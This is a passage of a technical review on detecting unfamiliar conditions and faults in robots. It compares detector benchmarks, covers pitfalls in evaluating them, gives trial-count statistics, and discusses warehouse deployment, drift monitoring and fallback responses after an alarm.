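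### Early benchmarks and PEDM

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) built a benchmark from seven simulated tasks. Three are classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and four involve robots that walk, run or hop. In each test run, one of eight changes begins at a random moment. Four affect the sensors: noise, a reading stuck at zero, wrong calibration and slow drift. The other four affect the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered parts, such as a heavier pole or a weaker engine. Danesh and Fern avoided changes that made the robot fall almost at once, because those are trivial to detect.

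Their detectors predicted the next observation and used the error as the score. Averaged over four types of model, AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor changes, depending on the task, but only 0.77 to 0.83 for dynamics changes. With their best type of model, an ensemble of five beat a single model on all seven tasks, for example by 0.85 to 0.78 on a two-legged walker. An ensemble can therefore improve an alarm based on prediction error even if nobody measures how much its models disagree.

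The average delay was only about five to seven steps, but the detectors raised alarms on 9% to 18% of normal steps, which Danesh and Fern consider too many for practical use. These false alarms make the delays look better than they are. In the cart task, where the rate was 18%, a false alarm would come after 5.6 steps on average if the alarms were independent, which is sooner than the measured delays of 6.5 to 6.8 steps.

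*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). PEDM has five networks that each predict a mean and a variance for the next state. At every step, it draws 200 possible next states from each network's prediction and compares all 1,000 with the observed state. The score is the smallest squared error.

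PEDM therefore contains an ensemble but measures prediction error, not disagreement. In the earlier slippery-floor example, five networks that predict about 1.00 metre with a standard deviation of 0.03 would produce samples down to roughly 0.90 metres. The transporter travelled 0.70 metres, about 0.20 metres less than the closest sample, so the score is high.

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on the cart, a running robot and two robot arms. They changed the robot's mass, altered its commands in three ways or pushed it with an outside force. For severe changes, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96. When they used the variance of the 1,000 samples as the score instead, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.74. This variance mixes disagreement with predicted noise, so it doesn't test disagreement alone. But they attribute the lower results to the networks often making similar predictions that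 are confident and wrong, which would also weaken a detector based only on disagreement.

For changes of about 1%, PEDM's AUROC was 0.47 to 0.58, close to guessing. Haider and colleagues find this acceptable because such changes reduced the robots' reward by no more than 1%. Their judgment is reasonable only if the reward covers everything that matters. They acknowledge that the physics could change drastically without affecting the reward, but they did not study such cases.

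Choosing a threshold was also difficult. For the running robot, setting the threshold at the highest score in held-out normal data gave an F1 of 0.60, while setting it at the average score gave 0.83. F1 combines the share of changes detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The running robot's test runs were at least five times as long as those of the other robots, so its normal data contained more extreme peaks, which raised the highest score.

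### When only the pattern of the noise changes

PEDM did little better than guessing on the tests that Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that real faults often persist. A smudge on a camera lens, for instance, causes a series of similar errors, not random ones. They therefore added noise to every run from the start, then changed its correlation over time while keeping its size the same. The noise at each step was independent at first, but after the change it depended on the noise one or two steps earlier.

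PEDM's average AUROC was 0.51 on a series of pure noise, 0.59 when the noise affected the observations, and 0.57 when it affected the simulated robot's state. The tasks were the cart, a reaching arm and, for observation noise only, a two-link pendulum.

PEDM scores each step separately, which explains most of this result. Suppose a laser's position errors are usually about 2 centimetres, to the left or right at random. After a fault, they are still about 2 centimetres but stay on the same side for several seconds. Each step looks much the same as before, so the fault is visible only in the sequence. Nasvytis and colleagues also tried adding up PEDM's scores over time. On the pure noise, this raised no alarm within the 200 steps, probably because squaring an error removes its direction.

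Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, calculates hundreds of statistics from the last ten values of each measured quantity. An isolation forest, a method that checks how easily random splits separate a case from the others, turns these statistics into a score. DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 and 0.83 on the two pure-noise tests, but only 0.55 to 0.71 on severe changes to the cart's dynamics, where PEDM's was 0.90 to 1.00. The researchers suggest combining the two detectors.

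In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) reduced DEXTER's statistics to two: the average of the last ten values, and the similarity of the latest value to the other nine. They tested this detector on the cart, the reaching arm and an arm that pushes an object. Over 24 tests with correlated noise, the average AUROC was 0.82 for DEEDEE, 0.75 for DEXTER and 0.60 for PEDM. DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. But PEDM was far better on four of the five severe dynamics changes to the reaching arm, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 against DEEDEE's 0.65 to 0.72.

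### Where plain disagreement placed in 2026

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine changes, all in one simulated spacecraft-landing task. It fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, then tested them on 20 runs per change. Each test run lasted up to 500 steps, with the change starting at step 166.

Five of the changes were edits to recorded observations: adding noise, setting values to zero, shuffling values over time, shifting the whole range and delaying the data. The other four affected the live simulation. In one, an engine command got stuck. In the other three, the spacecraft moved further than normal per step, either always, only when the main engine fired, or by a gradually increasing amount.

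The table gives averages over all nine changes. The third column shows the share of normal steps a detector would flag at the threshold that catches 95% of the changed steps. A delay of 334 steps means the alarm never sounded.

| Detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent values | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density of the training data | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
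| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder (error in reconstructing the input) | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Distance from the normal average | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Divergence of nearby trajectories | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Running sum of deviations | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

Plain ensemble disagreement came fourth on all three measures and was not the best detector for any of the nine changes. It would have to flag almost two thirds of normal steps to catch 95% of the changed ones. These results come from one simulated spacecraft with eight measured quantities, so the ranking may differ on a transporter.

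PEDM had the highest AUROC on three of the four live changes: 0.927 when the spacecraft always moved too far, 0.869 when the excess grew gradually, and 0.636 when it occurred only with the main engine. These changes make individual steps larger than predicted, and PEDM measures that difference directly. The results are compatible with those of the 2024 noise tests, because in those tests the errors stayed about the same size and only their order changed.

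PEDM would still have made a poor alarm in this test. It took 297 steps on average to detect the constant excess movement and never detected the excess tied to the main engine. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in held-out normal data, the rule that had already caused problems on the running robot, but used a high percentile for most other detectors. The delays partly reflect these different thresholds, so a fair comparison would give every detector the same false-alarm rate.

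### Controls against flattering results

A team should run each test twice, with and without the change, and keep everything else the same, as Khan and Šiljak did. In a live simulation, the two runs diverge once the change begins, because the robot reacts to it. In OOD-RL-Bench, a detector based on the density of the training data was best at finding the stuck engine, with an AUROC of 0.919. Mittag and colleagues caution that it responded to the unusual positions and speeds that the fault caused later, not to the fault itself.

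The normal cases should also come from the same time steps as the abnormal ones. Many tests compare scores after a change with scores before it, which favors any score that rises during a normal run. Mittag and colleagues checked this by comparing late steps with early ones in runs that contained no change. The score for diverging trajectories had an AUROC of 0.81 even though there was no change to detect. For real changes, its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when they compared each changed step with the same step of a normal run, while PEDM's fell only from 0.94 to 0.87.

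Run length can distort results even more. In many robot experiments, a run stops when the task succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. An alarm that sounds after 30 seconds, whatever the robot is doing, can then appear to detect failures very well.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, tested for this with a step counter. They replaced the score in Römer and colleagues' failure detector with the number of steps so far and kept the detector's calibration and alarm rules. On the Push-T task, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on failures and on successes) was 0.971 for the counter and 0.712 for the original detector. The counter matched or beat the detector on four of the five tasks.

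In a separate simulation with 816 new runs, changing only the rule for stopping a run raised the counter's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

A team can calculate the best result such a counter could achieve before testing any detector:

ceiling = ½ (1 + D)

At each step, the team takes the share of successful runs that have ended and subtracts the share of failed runs that have ended. D is the largest difference across all steps. If 95% of successful runs and no failed runs have ended after 30 seconds, D is 0.95 and the ceiling is 0.975. Li and colleagues found a ceiling of at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 published sets of runs.

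One remedy is to compare only runs that are still going at the same moment, which brings the counter's balanced accuracy down to exactly 0.5. When runs were compared this way a quarter of the way through the time limit, the real detector scored 0.533 on Push-T, so most of its apparent success had disappeared. Another remedy is to penalise late alarms. Under a measure that did this, the counter never significantly beat the real detector. An alarm for unfamiliar conditions needs the same check if a change makes missions longer, for example if robots drive more slowly on a wet floor.

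The length of recorded failures can also make detection look easier in simulation than on a real robot. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), simulated failures continued to the step limit, so about 65% of their frames came after the failure began. Operators stopped the real robot early, so only 9% to 14% of the frames, or about two seconds, came after that point. With equally few training runs, the detectors reached a median AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00 in simulation, compared with 0.70 and 0.60 on the robot.

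Testing several sizes of the same change shows how large it must be before the detector responds. Mittag and colleagues increased how far the spacecraft moved at each step:

| Movement compared with normal | PEDM's AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 0.608 |
| 1.30 times | 0.714 |
| 1.60 times | 0.826 |
| 1.90 times | 0.882 |
| 2.20 times | 0.927 |

The score of 0.927 reported earlier therefore applies only when the spacecraft moves more than twice as far as it should.

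Testing a detector on changes of different severity can also reveal suspicious scores. On the cart, DEXTER's average AUROC was 0.75 for minor changes and 0.62 for severe ones. On the pushing arm, DEEDEE did about equally well on both. A detector that responds to the change itself should normally detect larger changes more easily, so something else, such as the time since the start of the run, may have contributed to these scores. Runs without any change would have shown whether it did.

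A test should also include harmless changes, such as a different wall colour, and report the alarm rate for each. The lighting change in Khan and Šiljak's experiment was one such change. Without these cases, an alarm that goes off at every unfamiliar condition would look perfect. The team has to define "harmless" before the test, and in physical terms, such as no change in stopping distance, rather than by reward, because the reward may leave out a hazard.

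Finally, nobody should tune a detector on the changes used to test it. Li and colleagues found that the published settings for the failure detector had been chosen from its test results. When they chose the settings on one half of the test runs and scored the detector on the other, its time-weighted accuracy, which penalises late alarms, fell by 0.040 on average and by 0.153 on one task. Aljaafari and colleagues tuned one of DEEDEE's settings on 100 separate runs, but this is not enough if those runs contain the same kinds of change as the test. A team could, for example, tune on changes in lighting and load and keep every slippery floor for the test.

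### Why corrupted images are a poor test for floors and loads

Khan and Šiljak note that the two standard tests of how well models estimate their uncertainty under distribution shift change only the inputs. One corrupts images, and the other uses data from a new city, season or subject area. A detector can therefore do well on both but be unable to detect a dynamics shift, such as one caused by a slippery floor or an unmeasured load.

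The same gap appears in Danesh and Fern's tests without images, where every type of task had higher average scores for sensor changes than for dynamics changes. In OOD-RL-Bench, the best detectors scored at least 0.997 on four of the five edited recordings, but only 0.636 on the live change tied to the main engine.

An average over many kinds of change can hide a detector's weakness on one of them. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on eight kinds of image corruption and 0.50 on a slippery floor, its average is 0.94. A team that needs an alarm for changes in floor and load should ask for a separate result for each.

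## Testing and monitoring a detector in a warehouse

A benchmark score, even one reported separately for slippery floors, comes from a different floor, robot and set of sensors, so a team has to test its detector again on site. The team should start where a wrong or missing alarm does no harm, first by replaying logged missions and then by staging changes in a closed area. It should then run the detector silently during live work, logging alarms that nobody acts on. Alarms should affect the robots only after these tests.

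| Stage | What it measures | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of logged missions | False alarms on past work; software errors | Raw sensor data, commands, timestamps, outcomes, model and software versions |
| Staged changes | Missed changes; detection delay | Measured size and start time of each change, the manoeuvre, every score |
| Silent running | False alarms in current conditions | Every score and alarm, the threshold, robot, aisle, item type, outcome, results of spot checks |
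| Alarms that act | Effect on safety and throughput | All of the above, plus the robot's response, what staff found and how long it took |

The team should set pass marks before each stage. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a system for checking robot control programs before deployment, uses five, including no collisions and a drop rate of at most 3%. A program has to meet all five, so a good average can't make up for missing one.

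### Replaying logged missions

In a replay, the detector receives recorded data as if it were arriving live. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms. They consider this a fair test for a monitor that only watches, because the monitor receives what the control program would have produced. The test is no longer fair once alarms change what the robot does. They used a task only if the program closely reproduced the recorded actions when given the recordings. Running the same check on a warehouse log would reveal missing data or a wrong software version.

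Klein and Jeong (2026) published an example of a suitable log in *Autonomous mobile robot operations in production logistics*. The log covers nine eight-hour shifts that one mobile robot completed in a laboratory. It links 1,382 jobs to their individual steps and outcomes, and to the robot's position, speed and diagnostics. They kept blocked paths and timeouts, and released the raw records with the cleaned ones, which matters because cleaning can remove the events a detector should find. But their software stored the robot's state only when a value changed, and a dynamics ensemble needs records at regular intervals, as well as the motion commands.

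Most logs don't mark when conditions were unfamiliar. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes using an isolation forest to find unusual stretches of a legged field robot's motion, then watching replays of only those stretches and marking the slips. This saves labour, but any slip the forest misses stays in the records as normal.

### Staging changes in a closed area

The staged changes should include reduced friction, added load, worn suction cups and altered lighting, with results reported separately for each. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, disagreement responded only to the change in lighting, so someone who tested only with dimmed lamps would have approved a detector that misses slippery floors.

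To assess floor friction, Komarraju, Pearson and colleagues (2026) drove a wheeled robot over five surfaces, repeatedly accelerating and reversing to make the wheels slip (*Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction*). They recorded how much the wheels' speed differed from the body's and how long the body took to follow the wheels. A warehouse team could use the same manoeuvres on a wetted panel. The team should also drive the robot across the panel at normal speed, because testing only hard manoeuvres would overstate how often the alarm sounds in everyday driving.

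Staged trials can also measure the latest useful moment for an alarm. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) had an arm carry objects quickly on a flat tray. They repeated each failed run with an emergency stop at different times, halving the search interval until they found the latest stop that still kept the object on the tray. With 32 possible moments, this takes five repeats. The method assumes that the run goes the same way each time, which is less certain on a wet floor, so a team should repeat the stops near the latest useful moment.

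The same study illustrates why trials also need normal runs. Nine versions of an earlier novelty detector caught every failure, but in simulation only 37% to 39% of their alarms were correct. Each version's accuracy over all runs equalled its share of correct alarms, which is possible only if it flagged every run.

### How many staged trials are enough?

Suppose the detector catches a wet floor in all 60 trials. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest miss rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is

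p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

If a detector has no misses in 60 trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives 3/n as a rule of thumb for this upper limit after n trials without a miss. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses 90% confidence, so it needs only about 45 trials for the same 5% limit. At 95% confidence, one miss in 60 trials raises the limit to 7.7%, and the team would need 93 trials with only that one miss to lower it to 5%. A limit of 1% requires 299 trials without a miss.

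These numbers apply to each kind of change separately. If the team splits 60 trials evenly among friction, load, cups and light, and the detector succeeds in all 15 trials in a group, its miss rate for that kind of change could still be as high as 18%.

The trials also have to be independent, and *Physical AI* warns that a shared set-up or operator can make robot trials correlated. If the 60 runs cross only six puddles, ten times each, and the result depends entirely on the puddle, the team has six independent results and the limit is 39%. Similarly, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) says that for unseen objects, the number of objects counts, not the number of runs.

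Graded results give more information per trial than pass-or-fail results. That survey cites a comparison of control programs in which 18 graded trials established a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials. A team comparing two detectors should therefore record the delay and peak score in each trial. It should also fix the number of trials in advance, because the formula above doesn't hold if the team stops as soon as the results look good.

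### From silent running to live alarms

How long a detector should run silently depends on traffic. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) describes six robots at a Volvo truck plant that make up to 130 transports a day. At that rate, they would need just over two days to complete 299 missions, enough to establish a false-alarm rate below 1% if no alarm sounds. Establishing the 0.01% rate that the earlier fleet of 500 robots requires takes about 30,000 missions, which the six robots would complete in nearly eight months and the fleet in less than five hours. But five hours cover only one shift's light, goods and traffic, so a large fleet should still run silently for several weeks.

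Silent running provides little evidence about misses, so the staged trials remain the main source. Staff can inspect a random sample of missions without alarms, but even if all 299 missions in a sample are normal, up to 1% of missions without alarms could still be abnormal. In the fleet of 500, that would be about 1,500 a day, ten times the number of abnormal missions assumed in the earlier example.

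Once robots respond to alarms, the records become harder to interpret. If a robot slows after an alarm and doesn't slide, nobody knows whether it would have slid without slowing. Where a mistake would do little harm, as with a dropped parcel, the team can record a random share of alarms without having the robot respond, and compare the outcomes.

### What warehouses have published

As of early December 2026, no published account appears to describe a warehouse that uses disagreement among learned models as an alarm, though companies may have such alarms without reporting them. The most closely related studies each cover part of the question.

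In *Fail-RAG*, Salvi and Hu (2026) tested whether a monitor can recognise failures in warehouse handling tasks. Their software combines several camera frames into one image and looks up the most similar known failures in a database. It passes these to a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) and asks which parts of the operation are normal. The tests covered three simulated tasks (stacking boxes on a pallet, carrying loose goods and driving through a changed layout) and two physical ones (unloading a pallet and assembling a kit).

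Accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average than with the same model alone. The exception was one version of the goods-carrying task, where the database search also worked poorly. The test images were new but showed types of failure already in the database, so the test didn't measure how the method handles unfamiliar conditions. The frames were 0.4 to 20 seconds apart, which is too far apart for a transporter approaching a puddle.

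Amazon's closest study is about moving a detector to a new building. In *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained three vision models entirely in a laboratory to find bent or misplaced forks on the lifts that carry goods between floors. They then ran the models on 1,089 images from an operating facility.

| Model | Laboratory score (mean average precision) | False alarms at the new facility |
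|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 6.6% |
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 36.6% |
| RTMDet | 95.3% | 96.8% |

The models' laboratory scores were nearly equal, so the team could not have predicted from them that one model would flag almost every image. The study reports no miss rate. Accuracy and false-alarm rate add up to 100% for every model, so the images apparently contained only normal forks. At another facility, the team could not mount the camera where it was needed because of existing wiring. Liu and colleagues describe the work as an experiment, not a production deployment.

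The researchers are too optimistic in expecting to eliminate false alarms by requiring two anomaly predictions for the same fork. Each fork received about 54 predictions, four of which were anomalies. If errors were independent and the rule counted all 54 predictions, about 92% of normal forks would reach two. The rule could work only if it counted predictions over a short series of images, and even then it would not work if a fork's appearance caused the same error every time.

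A team could test its picking detector on *ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset from an Amazon warehouse. It contains images, videos and outcomes from more than 235,000 picks of over 190,000 different objects. A model that outlined objects had a mean average precision of 0.72 on the main images, but only 0.25 on images from another warehouse. That drop measures how much the images change between sites, the kind of input shift an ensemble should notice.

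The dataset also has a test for new items. For 20% of picks, the software has no reference image of the object and should report the object as unknown. The better baseline's identification rate fell from 79.5% to 63.6%, a loss of exactly a fifth, as expected of software that always names a known object. Mitash and colleagues did not test whether disagreement would rise on these picks.

Their results for damaged packages and double picks were far from practical. The image model found 57% of these defects with 5% false alarms, whereas they say the typical requirement is to find over 95% with under 1% false alarms. The sensor records are images and videos, so they can't be used to test an alarm that depends on vacuum pressure.

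The longest record comes from fixed equipment. *M2AD* (Alnegheimish, He and colleagues, 2025) used ten months of hourly readings from 130 machines at two Amazon sites. A learned model predicted each machine's motor current, vibration and temperature, and the software combined the prediction errors into one score. An alarm counted as correct if a work order for unplanned maintenance followed one to seven days later.

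| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms, Amazon's existing vibration limits | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct alarms, new method | 35.3% | 26.9% |
| Work orders preceded by an alarm, new method | 17.4% | 44.8% |

The share of correct alarms rose by 16 and 4 percentage points, but most alarms were still wrong when judged against work orders. Work orders are an imperfect standard, because staff may miss a real fault or repair one without filing an order. Some machines had records of how many packages they handled and when they were available. Adding these records as inputs cut false alarms on those machines by 16.5% and 12%. A transporter's alarm could likewise take traffic and load into account. The method raised about one alarm per machine every two months, a rate that Alnegheimish and colleagues consider important for keeping technicians' trust.

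### Separating a worn robot from a changed floor

A high prediction error can come from the robot or its surroundings, and it can be hard to tell which. *Detecting and Processing Anomalies in a Factory of the Future* describes the same difficulty for a factory transport system. Comparing robots across a fleet can separate the two causes because many robots visit the same places. The grid shows invented average prediction errors for four transporters in four aisles, where 1.0 is normal.

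| | Aisle A | Aisle B | Aisle C | Aisle D | Robot's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Robot 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Robot 3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Robot 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Aisle's average | 1.25 | 1.30 | 3.30 | 1.15 | 1.75 |

Every robot has large errors in aisle C, so the floor there has probably changed. Robot 3 has larger errors than the others everywhere, so it probably has a worn wheel or a faulty sensor. Together, these two effects explain Robot 3's score in aisle C. The overall average is 1.75, and adding 0.75 for Robot 3 and 1.55 for aisle C gives an expected score of 4.05, close to the actual 4.1.

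The same comparison works for arms. A torn suction cup affects every item type at one arm, whereas new packaging affects one item type at every arm. If scores rise at a whole site overnight, a software update is a likely cause, so the records need version numbers. If robot 3 works only in aisle C and no other robot goes there, the grid can't distinguish a fault in the robot from a change in the aisle. A supervisor can fix this by sending another robot through the aisle. The table uses prediction error because changes in the floor might not affect disagreement at all.

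Pooling also reveals shifts too small to notice in one mission. If a change raises scores by half a standard deviation, the average of 100 independent missions rises by five times its own standard deviation. Detection is delayed while those missions accumulate. In a fleet that completes 150,000 missions a day, an aisle with 1% of the traffic takes 96 minutes to collect 100 missions. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) likewise found that methods working on groups of images detect shifts well only once enough images have accumulated.

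### Detecting gradual drift

Some changes are so slow that no single day looks unusual. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) trains a small classifier to identify which of two robot missions was more recent. If nothing has changed, the classifier does no better than chance and is right half the time. The software starts a running value at 1, multiplies it by 1.46 after each right answer and by 0.54 after each wrong one, and raises an alert when the value reaches 100. Without drift, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. The fastest possible alert takes 13 right answers in a row.

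In simulations of a taxiing aircraft as evening fell, the new method raised an alert after 14 missions on average. An earlier method took 161 and missed the change in 34 of 100 trials. With no drift, the new method raised two false alerts in 300 trials. The researchers also tested it on a real floating robot that steered towards a docking target, and covered a little more of the target after each run. The method raised an alert at run 21, and the robot failed at run 30.

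The method is not meant to detect sudden events, although evidence builds up faster in a fleet because each robot's mission counts separately. It also responds to any trend, harmful or not, so a warehouse would have to compare missions from the same time of day. Otherwise, the change in light at every sunset would register as drift.

### Keeping the detector current

Operators have to monitor the performance of both the robot and its detector over time, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends. If a fleet averages 15 false alarms a day and they occur independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about four. A day with 30 false alarms is therefore a reason to investigate. So is a day with none, because the detector may have stopped working.

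A team should recalibrate the detector after it changes a model, control program, camera or type of tyre, or after staff accept new goods or a new layout as normal. A rise in alarms alone does not justify recalibrating, because the new threshold could hide a leak that nobody has found.

Recalibration can't repair a detector whose scores no longer separate good runs from bad ones, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. Jadhav and colleagues trained a failure monitor on one task, then changed the task or the version of the control program without notice. The monitor's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.536, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They then refit only the monitor's last layer after each run, using the run's success or failure as the label. This raised AUROC to 0.656, compared with 0.613 for a full reset at the switch. In simulation, the refitted monitor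 beat the unchanged one in four of five sets of tests.

Their threshold also adapts, but only after successful runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rises by 0.045 if the alarm sounded and falls by 0.005 if it didn't. Alarms before real failures therefore don't raise the threshold, which avoids part of the danger of the adaptive thresholds described earlier. But a run in which the robot safely crosses a slippery floor counts as a success, so an alarm that correctly detected the unfamiliar floor would still raise the threshold.

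An earlier system, described in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), compared a robot's predicted latent states with clusters of states from its past work. As the robot collected more data, the clusters covered more conditions. The system also allowed greater distances from the clusters for tasks in which people intervened less. Over three rounds of deployment, in simulation and on a real laboratory arm, the robots and their human helpers together succeeded in more than 95% of tasks. The system did better than three earlier methods on five simulated tasks, and the researchers attribute the difference to those methods' fixed thresholds.

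In a warehouse, though, people may intervene less because they are busy or have stopped trusting the alarm, and the limit would then loosen when it shouldn't.

Retraining the ensemble on flagged cases changes its disagreement scores. For the glossy pouch in the first example of disagreement, the standard deviation of the five scores might fall from 0.21 to 0.01, and the alarm would then correctly stay off for pouches. Scores for other items can shift too, so every retrained ensemble needs a new threshold.

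If the arm refuses every pouch that triggers the alarm, the records contain outcomes only for pouches that looked easy, and the retrained models may become too confident about the rest. Staff therefore have to let the arm try some of the flagged pouches under supervision. The training data should still exclude trips over wet floors, or the alarm may stop responding to them.

To notice such losses, the team needs a fixed set of old test cases that it never uses for training or calibration. The set should contain recordings from the staged trials, with each change's start time and deadline, and an equal number of normal runs. It should store raw sensor data, because a new image encoder can't use the latent states of an old one. After every update, the team replays the whole set and compares the results case by case, since an average could hide a loss.

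When a site accepts a once-unfamiliar condition as normal, the team should move that case to the list of runs that must not trigger an alarm and record who made the decision and when. Developers who see the same cases after every update will gradually tune the detector to them, so some cases should stay hidden from them until a major release. Existing recordings also can't represent new hardware, so the team has to repeat the staged trials in the closed area after a change of tyres or suction cups.

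## Deciding what the robot does after an alarm

Even a well-tested alarm prevents harm only if the robot or a person responds usefully. The best response depends on the hazard, the time left and the consequences of reacting to a false alarm.

| Response | Suitable for | Time needed | Cost of a false alarm | Can fail if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Slippery floor, poor visibility | 1.2 s from 2 to 1.41 m/s with gentle braking | About 4 s per 20 m | The hazard is already too close |
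| Replan | Unfamiliar aisle, doubtful pick | Computing time, plus room to turn | A detour, or an item left for later | The new plan is just as unfamiliar |
| Switch to a simpler controller | People or vehicles moving unpredictably | One control cycle, plus the manoeuvre | Slow work, sometimes a stall | Both controllers use the same faulty sensor |
| Ask a person | New packaging, unclear cause | Minutes | Staff time and a waiting robot | The robot can't wait safely |
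| Stop | Person nearby, lost position | Full braking time | A queue behind the robot | The robot is holding a slipping load or blocking an exit |

A robot can combine these responses. On a suspected wet floor, it could slow down at once, look for another route and call a person only if the alarm continues.

Switching to a simpler controller helps only if that controller works in the new conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes FORTRESS, which uses large general-purpose AI models to generate a fallback plan during operation. FORTRESS treats a plan as safe if it avoids known failures, but this is weak evidence of safety when the danger is new.

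A cautious fallback can also intervene too often. In the simulated block-pulling task, Seo and colleagues found that UNISafe filtered about 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the filter that ignored uncertainty. Frequent intervention can make a robot stall repeatedly, as the arm did in Cao and Bansal's test. Better image encoding may help. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, one of three designs blocked about half as many safe actions as the other two at the same calibration setting.

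### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose an arm is carrying a 23-kilogram parcel at 2 m/s, 1.5 metres above the floor, when an alarm indicates a leaking suction cup. Stopping within 0.2 seconds requires a deceleration of 10 m/s², about the same as gravity. The cups would briefly have to hold 1.4 times the parcel's weight, which could break the weakened grip. Stopping gently and waiting for help would also drop the parcel if the cups can hold for only ten more seconds and a person needs two minutes to arrive. Lowering the parcel to the floor at 0.25 m/s takes six seconds, so the arm should do that, provided nobody is underneath.

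A transporter can cause a different problem by stopping in an escape route. Suppose smoke from a small fire dims the cameras in one hall. The images are unfamiliar to every robot there, so dozens of robots raise alarms just as people head for the exits. If they all stop at once, some will be in the way. Driverless trucks should also brake automatically when they lose power, so a robot that shuts down there may be hard to push aside. The site should therefore mark areas where robots may not come to rest. A robot that raises an alarm in such an area should continue slowly to the nearest clear space, but still stop for anyone in its path.

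Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends planning how a robot may end each action, because stopping halfway can create new risks. The article concerns robots that lose their authorisation to act, but its test also suits alarms. The test is to interrupt the robot at random moments and compare what it does with the approved plan.

### SODA-MPC: from disagreement to a fallback

SODA-MPC (Contreras et al., 2024) combines an ensemble, a calibrated alarm and a fallback. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. The setting is a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

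1. Ten small neural networks each predict the pedestrian's next position from the last 14 positions.
2. The software calculates the variance of the predictions in the direction in which they differ most.
3. It compares this variance with the calibrated threshold, the 97th smallest of 100 scores.
4. Below the threshold, the car plans around the networks' average prediction.
5. Above it, the car ignores the prediction and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach.

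The last step uses reachability analysis, which calculates all the states something could reach within a given time. Contreras and colleagues assume a top speed of 4.5 m/s for the pedestrian, so the pedestrian could be anywhere within 4.5 metres of the starting point after one second and within 9 metres after two. The software repeats the check about every 0.2 seconds, so the car can return to normal planning after a false alarm.

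The car started at 10 m/s, with the pedestrian about 40 metres ahead. In ten simulations, the pedestrian followed a recorded path. In ten others, the pedestrian behaved normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran at the car at full speed, as if to stage an accident for insurance money.

SODA-MPC avoided a collision in all 20 simulations in which the pedestrian attacked, while a car that relied on the ensemble alone failed to avoid collisions. In the normal simulations, the car got past the pedestrian 60% of the time with SODA-MPC and 70% with the ensemble alone. A car that always used the reachability fallback avoided collisions but never reached its goal. The alarm therefore let the car make progress in ordinary conditions while keeping the fallback available.

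With only ten attacks, however, the true collision rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The detector recognised the attack in 210 of 230 checks (91.3%). All 20 misses came in the first two checks after the pedestrian turned, so the detector caught every attack but took about 0.4 seconds longer than an ideal detector would. At 10 m/s, the car travels about 4 metres in that time.

Contreras and colleagues also tested the alarm on Trajectron++, a larger traffic predictor, using recorded street scenes. The alarm flagged 91.7% of the altered pedestrian paths but also 13.9% of the normal ones. The threshold allowed about 4% false alarms per time step, but a single high score flagged the whole path. This test used the variance predicted by one model, so it provides little evidence about disagreement within an ensemble.

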